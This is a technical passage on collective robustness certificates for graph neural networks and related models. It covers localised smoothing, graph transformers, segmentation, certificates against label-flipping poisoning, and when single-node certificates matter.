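A receptive field includes every node that can affect a prediction, however weakly. APPNP averages preliminary predictions over the whole graph with PageRank weights, so distant nodes have some influence but usually very little. Its strict receptive field therefore covers everything within reach, and most of the gain from certifying nodes collectively disappears.

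Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, replaced the zeros and ones with weights. Their method, localised smoothing, divides the graph into clusters and uses different noise for each cluster's predictions. It adds little noise to nearby nodes, whose features matter most, and a lot to distant ones. The resulting base certificate guarantees the prediction for $v$ as long as

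$$\sum_u w_{vu}\,b_u<\eta_v$$

where $w_{vu}$ is small if the noise at $u$ was strong and $\eta_v$ measures the overall robustness of the prediction. These conditions fit into the same kind of program. Setting $w_{vu}=\psi_{vu}$ and $\eta_v=\rho_v$ gives back the earlier constraints.

In the twelve-node example, suppose a change inside a node's group still counts fully, a change outside it counts with a smaller weight, and the guarantee fails when the total reaches two.

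| Weight of a change outside the group | Groups that three changes can break | Nodes certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

At a weight of one half, the attacker makes one change in each of three groups. Each group then has a total of $1+2\times\tfrac12=2$, which is just enough. So in this example, a little outside influence doesn't reduce the benefit, but moderate influence removes most of it.

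On Citeseer, localised smoothing with five clusters gave APPNP a better combination of accuracy and certified robustness than uniform noise did, especially against deleted attributes. In some cases, accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher. The method divided 500,000 noisy samples among the clusters, so each prediction used a fifth as many as under uniform noise. The tests covered changes to attributes, so they don't show whether the method helps against added links.

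### Graph transformers

In many graph transformers, a newer type of model, every node can draw on every other node in each layer. The weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$ is $e^{s_{vu}}/\sum_k e^{s_{vk}}$, where $s_{vu}$ is a learned score. An exponential is never zero, so every node influences every other, whether or not they are linked. The collective program with strict receptive fields is then no better than certifying each node separately and counting the results, even if the attacker can only change features.

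Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, attacked five graph transformers and found that some could be extremely fragile, in some cases more so than ordinary GNNs. Training against the attacks could make the transformers considerably more robust. They did not compute certificates, so their results don't show how many predictions one could guarantee.

Edge changes can also spread through the information that transformers receive about the graph. One design uses the shortest distance between each pair of nodes. In the earlier graph of two groups joined by a bridge, deleting the bridge changes this distance for all 25 pairs with one node in each group.

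Localised smoothing might help if a transformer gave most of its attention to a few nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues note that transformers can learn such patterns, but the important nodes need not be nearby, which makes it harder to decide where to put the noise. A poor choice would weaken the guarantees or lower the accuracy, but the certificate would still be valid.

One of the five designs, the Spectral Attention Network, offers more control because it handles linked and unlinked nodes separately. In each layer, unlinked nodes get a share $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the attention, where $\gamma$ is a setting, so they get about 9% at $\gamma=0.1$. It is an open question whether such a limit would lead to useful collective certificates.

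### Images with many labels

Image segmentation also makes many predictions from one shared input. The model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or sky, and an attacker who wants to change the labels in two corners has to do it with a single altered picture. Certifying each pixel separately and counting how many are certified is therefore as pessimistic as doing the same for the nodes of a citation network. The same is true for a model that labels each word in a document.

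Conversely, some graph tasks have separate inputs. A model that predicts whether each molecule in a collection is toxic receives one graph per molecule, so an attacker can alter each graph independently after training. For collective certificates, the important distinction is therefore between shared and separate inputs. The usual contrast between images and graphs arises because researchers mostly compare image classification with node classification.

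Schuchardt and colleagues also tested localised smoothing on segmentation, using 100 photographs, each divided into a grid of 15 cells. In one comparison, counting the pixels separately gave no guarantees for changes with a Euclidean length above 0.45. The collective program raised this limit to 1.15 using the same base certificates.

However, using a different kind of noise for each of the 15 cells takes 15 times as many noisy pictures. Uniform noise did better over most of the range when the researchers allowed it the same total number of pictures. They concluded that each pixel's prediction depended on too much of the picture for localised smoothing to make up for the extra sampling. Citation networks suited localised smoothing better because linked papers carry most of the relevant information.

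### Poisoned training data

The shared-input argument is stronger for poisoning, because one altered training set determines all later predictions. Sabanayagam and colleagues extended their exact certificate for flipped labels from one test node to the whole test set. Four flips on Cora-ML could change any single prediction but not all of them at once, because the attacker must use the same flips against every node. The certificates for evasion give only lower bounds, so loose bounds could explain part of the difference between separate and collective counts. For flipped labels, both counts are exact for infinitely wide networks, so the difference reflects a real restriction on the attacker.

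The collective version also revealed a pattern that earlier attacks had not. On every dataset, the worst-case robustness of most models fell little or not at all as the attacker flipped more labels within a range of medium-sized budgets.

The newest certificates based on voting still treat nodes one at a time. *AGNNCert*, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), and the 2026 method of Gosch and colleagues each return the number of changes that one target node's prediction can withstand. The 2025 paper covers arbitrary changes to the training graph.

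Counting these results separately ignores which models cast which votes. Suppose five models vote on three nodes with two possible classes, and one changed edge can corrupt one model.

| Node | Models that vote for the predicted class |
|---|---|
| $u$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| $v$ | 3, 4, 5 |
| $w$ | 1, 4, 5 |

Each of the three predictions wins by three votes to two, so corrupting one model that voted for it can change it, and none can be certified separately. But no model voted for all three predictions, so at least one stays the same whichever model the attacker corrupts. In 2022, Chen and colleagues published a collective certificate for bagging, a related method in which models trained on different samples of the data vote.

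Better single-node certificates still help collective ones. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) developed tighter and faster bounds for changed features on single nodes, and they explain that the collective program can use these as its base certificates. A larger $\rho_v$ for any node can raise the collective count but never lower it.

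### When to certify a single node

A collective certificate gives the number of safe predictions without identifying them. In the twelve-node example, nine predictions survive, but the attacker chooses which group to break, so no individual node has a guarantee. If a bank refuses someone a loan because a model classified their account as fraudulent, a proof that 75% of classifications are stable doesn't help that person, who needs a certificate for their own account.

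The single-node question is also the right one if the attacker has only one target. A fraudster who wants to clear their own account has no reason to use any of the budget on other accounts. When $T$ contains one node, the sum has one term, so the two ways of counting give the same result.

The collective count assumes that the model makes all its predictions on the same altered graph. But if a platform checks one account on Monday and another on Tuesday, a fraudster could add links for the first check, remove them overnight, and add different links for the second. The model then makes each prediction on a different altered graph, so the separate count is correct if the fraudster has the full budget each day.
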